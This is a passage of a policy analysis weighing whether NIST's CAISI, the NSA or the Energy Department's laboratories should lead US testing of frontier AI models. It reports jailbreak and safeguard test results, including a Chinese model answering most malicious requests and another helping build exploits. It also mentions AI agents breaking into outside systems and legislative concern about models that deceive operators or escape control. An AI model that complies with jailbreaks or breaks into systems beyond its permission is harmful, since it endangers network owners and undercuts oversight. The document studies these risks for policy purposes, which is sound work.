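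NIST also reported results for jailbreaking, where a user words a forbidden request to get round a model's refusals. With a common technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models itself, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. In its later report on GLM-5.2, the centre warned that results from a developer's online service might differ from its own, especially on security. The 94% figure is therefore most useful to an organisation that plans to download the model and run it.

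The evaluation also found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average over the 13 performance benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### Has CAISSI published anything unwelcome to American companies?

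CAISI has published results that favour a Chinese model, at least on price. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reported that the model was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Seven months earlier, lower prices had been a selling point for the American side. CAISI published the reversal under the same Commerce Secretary, which is better evidence of its independence than a statement of principle would be.

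The V4 report also shows why a government might want its own tests. DeepSeek's published scores put V4 about level with American models released two months before it. In CAISSI's tests, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months before V4. CAISSI had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick ones that made V4 look bad, and some of the benchmarks were not public. On PortBench, a private CAISSI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although DeepSeek's figures had put the two models roughly level. To check that it had set V4 up properly, CAISSI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark.

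To turn many scores into one, CAISSI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises as its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good, so on a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

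The single number depends on CAISI's choice to give equal weight to hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 96% on two mathematics benchmarks and 97% on the third, nearly level with the best American models, but it was far behind on hacking. A reader who cares mainly about cyberattacks would want a separate estimate.

In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's overall ability matched that of an American model released about six months earlier. In hacking, where the gap matters most, it matched one released about four months earlier. Much stronger American models existed by the time of the assessment. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview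 earned 57.2%.

In the safeguards tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to help build the attack in ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no such purpose. CAISI added that anyone who runs a downloadable model can remove its refusals. The testers also seem to have treated the Chinese developer, Z.ai, fairly. They used its recommended prompt for the mathematics tests because the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

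A small civilian office can do all of this work well, since the models are free to download and most of the tasks don't involve secrets. The work is weaker evidence of how well CAISI tests unreleased American models, which is what the agreements are for. The public has seen much less of that testing, and the centre stopped publishing its assessments altogether in the summer of 2026.

### Money, staff and leadership

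CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Automated tests on downloaded models are fairly cheap, but trials with human volunteers and long attempts by experts to break a model cost far more. A centre with $10 million can't run many of them on every new model from five companies. This limit is the main practical reason for OpenAI's appeal, and it also gives CAISSI's rivals an argument, because the NSA and the Energy Department already have large technical staffs and secure buildings.

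The centre describes itself as "a startup within government", with offices in San Francisco and Washington. In December 2025 it was recruiting software engineers, AI researchers, structural biologists and specialists in cyber defence and biosecurity. AI companies want many of the same people. Some of the centre's staff have since left, and the centre is so small that a few departures could remove most of its expertise in one subject.

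Its leadership has been even less stable. Fall, who worked in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over in April 2026 after the administration fired his predecessor within days. He resigned in July, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. On 21 July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting head.

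Raman, who still held the post on 8 November 2026, was new to NIST. According to MeriTalk's *Arvind Raman Begins as NIST Director*, he was sworn in on 30 June, three weeks before he took on CAISSI. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and his research was on microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. He may manage AI testing well, but he also has to run all of NIST. The centre has had three heads since April, although developers were promised a single point of contact.

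### The pull towards the White House

Raman may not have full control of the centre either. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that cited a senior Commerce official. The official said the White House had become involved about six months earlier, when Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISSI jointly with him. That would have been around April, when Fall's predecessor lost his job. Cairncross later got much of what he wanted in the June order.

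A White House official gave The Information a less friendly explanation for the plan to move three senior CAISSI officials. The official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. If both accounts are right, the joint management had not worked very well. The informal reporting to the White House that former officials described to the Associated Press in November sounds like a looser arrangement.

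Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's judgements on matters such as bioweapons, or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Political control would weaken the case for a civilian lead, because developers and the public are supposed to trust CAISSI for measuring models and leaving decisions to others. If its senior staff answer to the people making those decisions, reassuring results will be harder to believe, as will alarming ones about companies the president dislikes.

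One objection is that independence is worth little to an office without influence. Some people told AP that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This objection has some merit. CAISI had a clear mandate from Commerce in the first half of 2026, yet the White House wrote an order on testing that didn't name it. An office with allies in the White House might have done better. As of November, however, reports described a change in who gives the centre its orders, while its budget was still $10 million.

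Obernolte's bill offers another way to fund the centre. A budget from Congress would make it less dependent on a patron, but it would still need a clearer job. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting private evaluators, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked AP "what role does government testing actually play" if the companies hire their own. Supporters of a civilian lead need a better answer than that companies can drop private evaluators, because they can drop CAISI too.

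## The case for the National Security Agency

Officials who want security agencies to lead think the urgent question about a frontier model is what it would let a hostile state or a criminal gang do to American networks. The NSA's staff already work on that question, since they break into foreign computers and defend the government's own.

### What officials have said

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are the officials most closely linked with this view, but their best-known remarks defend Order 14409 and don't argue for the NSA by name. According to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference in August that he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" for industry and government to share information, and that regulations would be out of date within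 48 hours. CyberScoop also reported his September remark that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". If rules go out of date that quickly, a permanent team that keeps changing its tests makes more sense than a fixed standard. The team could be based at the NSA, though the same reasoning would also support a larger CAISSI.

Bessent became concerned about AI through banking. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* describes an April meeting at which he, the Federal Reserve chair at the time and the heads of the largest banks discussed Anthropic's Mythos model. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May he was complaining in private that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. At a Senate hearing the day after Trump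 signed the order, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk. Answering a later question about AI agents, Bessent said that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). People on the security side therefore disagreed about speed, and some of their sympathisers in Congress wanted much more than the order gave them.

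Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." As DiMolfetta pointed out, "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's online service, run a copy on government computers, or test a model against classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant, or whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

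The best public argument that the government is ready to assess frontier models comes from an unnamed former official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The official said that intelligence agencies used to need "a lot of hand holding" from the company, which explained what it expected a model to do, but now felt able to test models themselves. The draft order that the official had seen would have empowered the NSA to run classified evaluations. The signed order divides work on the benchmark among three departments, although the NSA Director still decides which models count as covered.

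### Why an intelligence agency might test better

First, NSA analysts know how real attacks work. A model's score in a hacking competition is weak evidence of whether it could break into a water company's control system. Analysts who follow foreign hackers know which methods those hackers use now, so they can ask whether a model would give the hackers anything new.

Some of this knowledge reaches the public in warnings that the agency issues with its partners. The NSA lists one from July 2026 on Iranian-affiliated hackers who exploited programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Another, from October, describes hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated tools with manual work. Both would help a tester set a realistic baseline. A model that automates a step in an attack adds little if a foreign group can already automate it, but might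 add a lot if the group still does it by hand.

Kosiba made a broader claim at a military technology conference in August. "Our adversaries are investing resources in AI capabilities designed to penetrate our networks," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* (2026). As a senior NSA official, he has an interest in stressing the threat, and outsiders can't check the secret evidence behind his claim, though the published warnings support a weaker version of it.

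The agency also has staff with security clearances and computers approved for classified work. The Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* put its workforce at more than 30,000, larger than the CIA's. Its elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, was due for a large budget increase from October 2026. NSA testers could build a task around a real military system, run it on a classified network, and ask colleagues who hack such systems to judge the result. CAISI can't easily do that on $10 million a year.

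Warner said in June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours (Blaze News, *Too hot to handle*, 2026). The agency also has to learn how to run commercial models on its own secret networks. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the NSA and Cyber Command, which handles the military's hacking and cyber defence, formed a joint task force for this purpose in spring 2026. Most of its technical expertise was to come from the NSA's AI centre.

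The NSA's overall size is a poor guide to how many of its staff can test a language model, though. A former official told Prensa Libre that the agency was pleading with people who had left, especially leaders, to come back. The NSA also depends on AI companies for models, and parts of it temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of the administration's export dispute with the company.

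Third, the NSA can act on what it learns. When its staff find a weakness, they can warn the people who run military and intelligence networks and recommend a fix. The agency also warns the wider public. On 21 October, for example, it urged organisations to install fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers.

One episode shows how this could work with AI. American developers had told the government about discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography now used to protect things like bank transfers and private messages. The NSA, Cairncross's office and CISA studied the discoveries with the companies. On 2 December they announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers (2026), a payments news site. They did not name the affected systems. That judgement required knowing both how far the discoveries went and what the vulnerable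 cryptography protected, and few civilian testers would know the latter. But the companies, not the NSA, found the problem, so the episode is better evidence that the agency should hear about findings than that it should run the evaluations.

The payment systems that worried Bessent also depend less on the NSA than on arrangements led by CISA and the Treasury. Banks, hospitals and local utilities don't take orders from the NSA. Under Order 14409, CISA directs the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first.

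These arguments don't settle who should be in charge, because NSA specialists could write secret tasks for a test that CAISI leads, as the TRAINS Taskforce allows. Supporters of an NSA lead can answer that secrets spread each time another agency joins, and that a tester who must ask for help will be slower in a crisis. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency.

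### The NSA's AI centre

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, bringing together the agency's existing work on AI security. The center was to develop good practice, evaluation methods and ways of judging risk so that the armed forces, intelligence agencies and defence companies could adopt AI safely (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). Nakasone said it would work with industry, the national laboratories, universities, other intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and "select foreign partners".

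He defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". An enemy might slip false examples into a model's training data, hijack a model while it works, or trick it into giving away secrets. These are dangers to the people who use a model, whereas Order 14409 deals with what a model can do to other people's computers when an attacker uses it. The centre's staff may be good at handling both kinds of danger, but the centre was set up mainly for the first.

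The NSA placed its AI Security Center in its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, as SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reported. That office works with companies and foreign partners to protect the defence industry, so the AI centre is, at least formally, part of the agency's defensive side. In 2024 Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said that the centre could be most useful in protecting developers' intellectual property and defending models against misuse, according to the Defense Department's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* (2024).

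Its published work is mostly advice. The NSA released guidance on strengthening the security of AI systems in April 2024 and on protecting the data they use in May 2025. In May 2026 the NSA announced the centre's guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The October guidance on loss of control, which the centre wrote with CAISSI and others, comes closest to evaluation because it tells testers how to contain a dangerous agent. These documents help organisations use or test AI, but they don't report test results for any model.

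The NSA's page on the centre gives no staff numbers, budget or list of evaluations. The agency's size suggests that the centre could draw on far more people than CAISI can, but an outsider can't confirm that it does. Readers can object to the choice of benchmarks in CAISI's report on a Chinese model, but the NSA has published nothing comparable on American models. Anyone who thinks the NSA should lead because of its skill is therefore relying on its reputation in other work.

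The centre may also have moved. In September, Prensa Libre reported that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, planned to create five new organisations inside the NSA from October, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity. It was unclear whether they would replace the existing divisions or overlap with them. The centre was still named on guidance in late October, by then under the name Super Intelligence Security Center.

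### Does the agency know enough beyond hacking?

The NSA's main work doesn't teach its staff to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would succeed. Other agencies know more about biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons. This gap matters less under Order 14409 than it would under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, which would extend the NSA's reviews beyond hacking. The NSA could bring in specialists from the Energy Department, but it would then be coordinating other people's expertise, as CAISSI already does, and its own secrets would help little.

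Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave another gap. The White House told developers in August that the voluntary testing programme would not include them, according to DiMolfetta. That is understandable, since the programme is about early access and these models are available to everyone once released. But a foreign hacking group can also run them without an account that a company could close. The NSA doesn't need permission to test a published model and may well be doing so in secret, while CAISI has done such testing publicly.

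### When a test finds a flaw worth keeping

Conflict of interest is a more serious problem. A "zero-day" is a flaw in software that its maker doesn't know about. If the NSA tells the maker, everyone who installs the fix is safer. If the agency keeps quiet, it may be able to use the flaw to read a foreign government's messages, but American users of the same software stay exposed. New models are good at finding such flaws, so an agency that tests these models may collect many.

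The NSA does both defence and intelligence collection, and the two overlap, so the same test of a model can serve either purpose. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) describes the agency's cybersecurity directorate as focused on both. According to New York Times reporting summarised by DiMolfetta, the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to check how well the model could spot weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

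The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the rules in November 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have a few days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. A board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, tries to agree on what to do and votes if it can't. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence the flaw could yield. An agency that disputes the decision can appeal to the National Security Council. The rules favour telling the maker, and each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

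In 2017 the public also saw the harm that can result from keeping a software flaw secret. An unknown group had published EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a weakness in Windows. Attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, which shut down computers in British hospitals and at the shipping company Maersk. Microsoft had issued a fix before the outbreaks, but many organisations had not installed it.

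The 2017 rules were not written with AI testing in mind. Suppose a model under test finds 40 unknown flaws in a popular email server. The rules exempt open, unclassified research, so CAISSI might be able to report all 40 to the maker at once. In a classified NSA test, the flaws would normally go to the board, and a hacking unit could ask to keep a few. The board reviews flaws one at a time, so it might also struggle with hundreds. But AI also makes it more likely that a rival will soon find the same flaw with a similar model, which makes secrecy less valuable and should make the board more willing to disclose.

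The access agreement may also affect whether flaws found by a model are disclosed. Order 14409 lets developers hand over models under conditions on use and non-disclosure, and the 2017 rules make an exception where an agreement with a private partner limits what the government may disclose. A developer could insist that any flaws its model finds go straight to the software's maker, or the agreement could keep them secret. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know which is more likely.

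Defenders of the NSA can fairly reply that the disclosure process applies to the whole government, so the conflict remains when another agency runs the test. American agencies also rely on the same commercial software as everyone else, which gives the NSA a strong reason to get it repaired. The clearinghouse exists to fix flaws, and Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told the Black Hat audience that it would allow reporting and disclosure "at scale". Even so, the agency that runs a test learns of the flaws first and has the most influence over what others hear. A written rule requiring that flaws found in a pre-release test be reported to the software's maker by a fixed deadline would remove much of the objection, but Order 14409 contains no such rule.

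### Will developers and foreign customers trust the NSA?

A voluntary scheme needs developers who are willing to show a tester their worst results. OpenAI made its preference for CAISI plain in June, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing skills and its relationships with the leading companies, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic had a stronger reason to be cautious about the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. The department had demanded access for "all lawful purposes", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. If Anthropic gave the NSA an unreleased model, it would be giving it to part of an organisation that it was fighting in court.

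Despite the dispute, the NSA worked with Anthropic, obtaining exemptions and using Mythos experimentally. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the order mostly brings more agencies into the testing that the big developers had already agreed to do with CAISI. If so, the change is a smaller demand on the companies than it first seems. They can also expect the NSA to guard their models carefully, although its own hacking tools have leaked, including EternalBlue.

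Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because the agency's job is to collect foreign communications. In Bethesda, Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, but American surveillance law protects Americans far more than it protects a German bank or an Indian hospital. Allied governments do publish advice with the NSA, such as the NSA-backed guidance on AI agents that Australia's signals agency led in April 2026, but governments that share intelligence with Washington aren't typical customers.

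An earlier case shows how the damage can spread to a civilian agency. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a weakness in a method of generating random numbers for encryption. NIST, which had adopted the method as a standard, advised people to stop using it that year and dropped it from its guidance in 2014. Confidence in NIST suffered even though nobody had proved that the weakness had been used. CAISSI, which is part of NIST, now invites the NSA into its tests.

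## The case for the Energy Department's national laboratories

Few people dispute that scientists who understand nuclear weapons should check whether an AI model could help someone build one. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in September 2025 that the Energy Department go further and test frontier models for every serious danger, from weapons to AI systems that escape their operators' control. Most of the public evidence concerns weapons and biology, so it only partly supports their proposal.

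### Why companies can't write the nuclear test

The Atomic Energy Act protects a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946 and kept when it rewrote the Act in 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official first has to decide that it needs protection. If a physicist with no clearance works out the design of a warhead part from library books, that design is secret under the wording of the Act. Passing it on can be a crime if the physicist has reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States or help another country.

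The courts have barely tested this rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. It is also unsettled how the rule applies to a secret that a chatbot works out for itself.

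An AI developer's staff can ask a model about published nuclear physics, but without the Energy Department's authorisation they can't see the classified facts that a full test would have to cover. If they press the model for warhead details and save its best replies, they may be storing Restricted Data on an ordinary company server. A developer therefore needs cleared people and approved computers, and the department controls access to both for nuclear weapons work.

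The department's position is unusually secure because only an act of Congress could remove its powers over nuclear secrets. Order 14409 also contains the standard clause that nothing in it impairs the authority the law gives a department.

The laboratories are indispensable for assessing nuclear risks, but a chatbot's advice may help an attacker relatively little in that field. A terrorist group with a perfect design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard. In biology, by contrast, people can grow and engineer dangerous agents with common equipment, so skill is one of the main barriers, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, note in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Supporters of testing models for nuclear risks can answer that some states already have the material,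 and that even a small chance of helping a bomb programme justifies having a few expert testers.

### A nuclear filter built without the secrets

The best-documented nuclear work began in April 2024, when Anthropic and NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, agreed to assess Anthropic's Claude models. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming them in a secure environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top-secret settings, so NNSA was a possible customer as well as a tester.

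In August 2025, the partners announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. According to Anthropic, NNSA used its red-teaming to list signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they turned it into a classifier without NNSA having to explain what a correct weapon design looks like.

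Testing raised a second confidentiality problem, because Anthropic didn't want to give its users' conversations to a weapons agency. Instead, it used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some innocent. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and the two repeated the cycle to improve the results.

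The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the innocent ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful for these figures to be consistent. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 innocent, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty-one innocent prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of innocent conversations would still classify all 81 correctly about one time in twelve. Real users ask about nuclear subjects for school, work and curiosity far more often than for weapons. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 innocent nuclear conversations and ten dangerous ones, a 3% false alarm rate would produce 3,000 mistaken flags alongside nine or ten correct ones.

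When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged people discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. Its real-world detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it missed.

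Anthropic published the classifier's error rates but no findings on how much Claude itself knows about weapons, which an evaluation would measure. The project is good evidence that the laboratories can share useful knowledge with a company without revealing secrets. Anthropic offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they could use it whichever agency leads on testing.

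### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos to test whether GPT-4o, which could take in speech and images, helped experts and novices with practical laboratory biology. Earlier studies had mostly used written tasks, on which GPT-4 gave a mild uplift in information that could help create a biological threat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). The new study was meant to measure how well people could carry out a procedure, which is harder than knowing its steps.

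Romero-Severson and colleagues' December 2025 study was smaller than the announcement suggested. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five to use only the internet. Each participant worked alone for three days. Participants had to put a ring of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, and prepare a sample for a machine to check for the protein. Anyone who failed could try once more. The task was a safe stand-in for the kind of procedure an attacker might need.

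| Result | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Machine confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but chance could easily explain it. If the model made no difference at all, a lead of at least three to one on the first attempt would still appear about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, the groups differed by one person. The researchers call the study a pilot, say that it was too small for statistically significant results, and describe the outcome as "consistent with" uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary of the work released five months earlier, said more confidently that the findings showed ways in which AI can improve novices'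 skills.

The task was also too easy. Most of the control group eventually completed it, which left little room for a model to help. An expert advised volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised the success rates of both groups.

Some of the most useful results came from watching people work. While the team was designing the study, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers suggest that a model's instructions for specific equipment might be a good place for a safeguard. The volunteers who used o1 didn't have this problem, but some complained that its long answers slowed them down.

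The researchers doubt that anyone can run such trials on every new model, since each takes weeks or months. This one appeared 17 months after the announcement, when OpenAI had already released GPT-5. They recommend running a few large trials to find out where models help, then building automated tests from the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger randomised trial, run by others, in which novices attempted five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. It describes earlier hands-on studies, including the one at Los Alamos, as tiny or short.

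None of this biology was secret, so a civilian institute with a laboratory, an ethics board and enough money could have run the same study. Los Alamos already had the laboratory and the ethics board, and it paid for the pilot from its internal research fund.

### Computers, staff and the Genesis Mission

In 2024 Los Alamos said the department's "unique data, leadership computing and workforce" made it well suited to this work. The department has 17 national laboratories, which together employ tens of thousands of people. Its El Capitan supercomputer, at Lawrence Livermore in California, became the fastest in the world in late 2024 and is mainly used for classified work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos also has a group that assesses AI risks.

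Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so the speed of the laboratories' computers matters less than having machines on classified networks, where a tester can run a company's model alongside secret data. CAISI would have to borrow such facilities. The laboratories also have more freedom over pay than a civil service office, since contractors run nearly all of them. Triad National Security, for instance, manages Los Alamos for NNSA. But a physicist who simulates warheads may not be good at testing chatbots, and the laboratories' total staff, like the NSA's, is a poor guide to their skill at this work.

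The laboratories' computers are also busy with other work. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that the department has set out 26 challenges in energy, science and national security. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) reports that nearly 300 projects won funding. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a plan led by Idaho National Laboratory to build nuclear power plants faster with AI, which gives that project twice as much money a year as CAISSI.

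The mission's announced aims don't include testing companies' models. Officials could add that task, since the platform will bring together the computers and expert staff that testers need. For now, though, the mission gives the laboratories a reason to use AI, and testers would have to compete with the mission for computer time.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same general threshold that Biden used for company reports in 2023. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a law to adopt it. A developer that trained a dangerous model with slightly less computing could therefore stay outside the program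 for some time.

Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary needed for the tests, including the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a model, even as a free download, without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill would penalize developers who refuse to cooperate, but not those whose models do badly. After a test, the department would give the developer a report on the risks, but a developer that had cooperated could release the model anyway. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to wait for the report.

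The department would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weapons use by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and models that deceive their operators. They also include serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. Testers would have to try to bypass a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers are likely to use. The programme would also have to arrange classified tests by independent outsiders, as far as feasible.

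Within 360 days, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. The programme would also have to develop options, possibly including nationalisation, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the programme as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. *Review* (2025), a commentary on the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, objects that the bill provides no new money and that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation. The complaint about money is serious, because a department that had to use its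 existing budget to test every large model for everything from germ warfare to job losses would probably do much of it badly. The complaint about regulation describes the bill fairly, but the sponsors openly want permanent oversight, and a licensing system would need another act of Congress.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, citing the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By then, House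 Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November elections. Like the other pending bills on testing, this one will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

Even senators who want compulsory testing don't agree that the Energy Department should do it. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes negotiations between the Senate majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under their proposal, the Commerce Secretary could send government auditors to test companies' products. Hawley's bill, which would give testing to the Energy Department, starts at a disadvantage because it is before Cruz's committee, which oversees the Commerce Department.

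Other bills would give the laboratories part of the work. A House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI and have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up shared facilities for evaluating AI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. A Senate bill described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* would set up something similar using the national laboratories. Blackburn sponsors both that bill and Hawley's, so she evidently doesn't think Congress has to choose between them.

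### Can the department test what it promotes?

The Energy Department wants AI to succeed. In December 2025 it signed Genesis agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ExecutiveGov's *INL, NVIDIA Partner to Advance AI-Driven Nuclear Deployment*. Google and Microsoft build models that the department would have to test, and an official who finds a serious flaw in a partner's model may feel some pressure to play it down.

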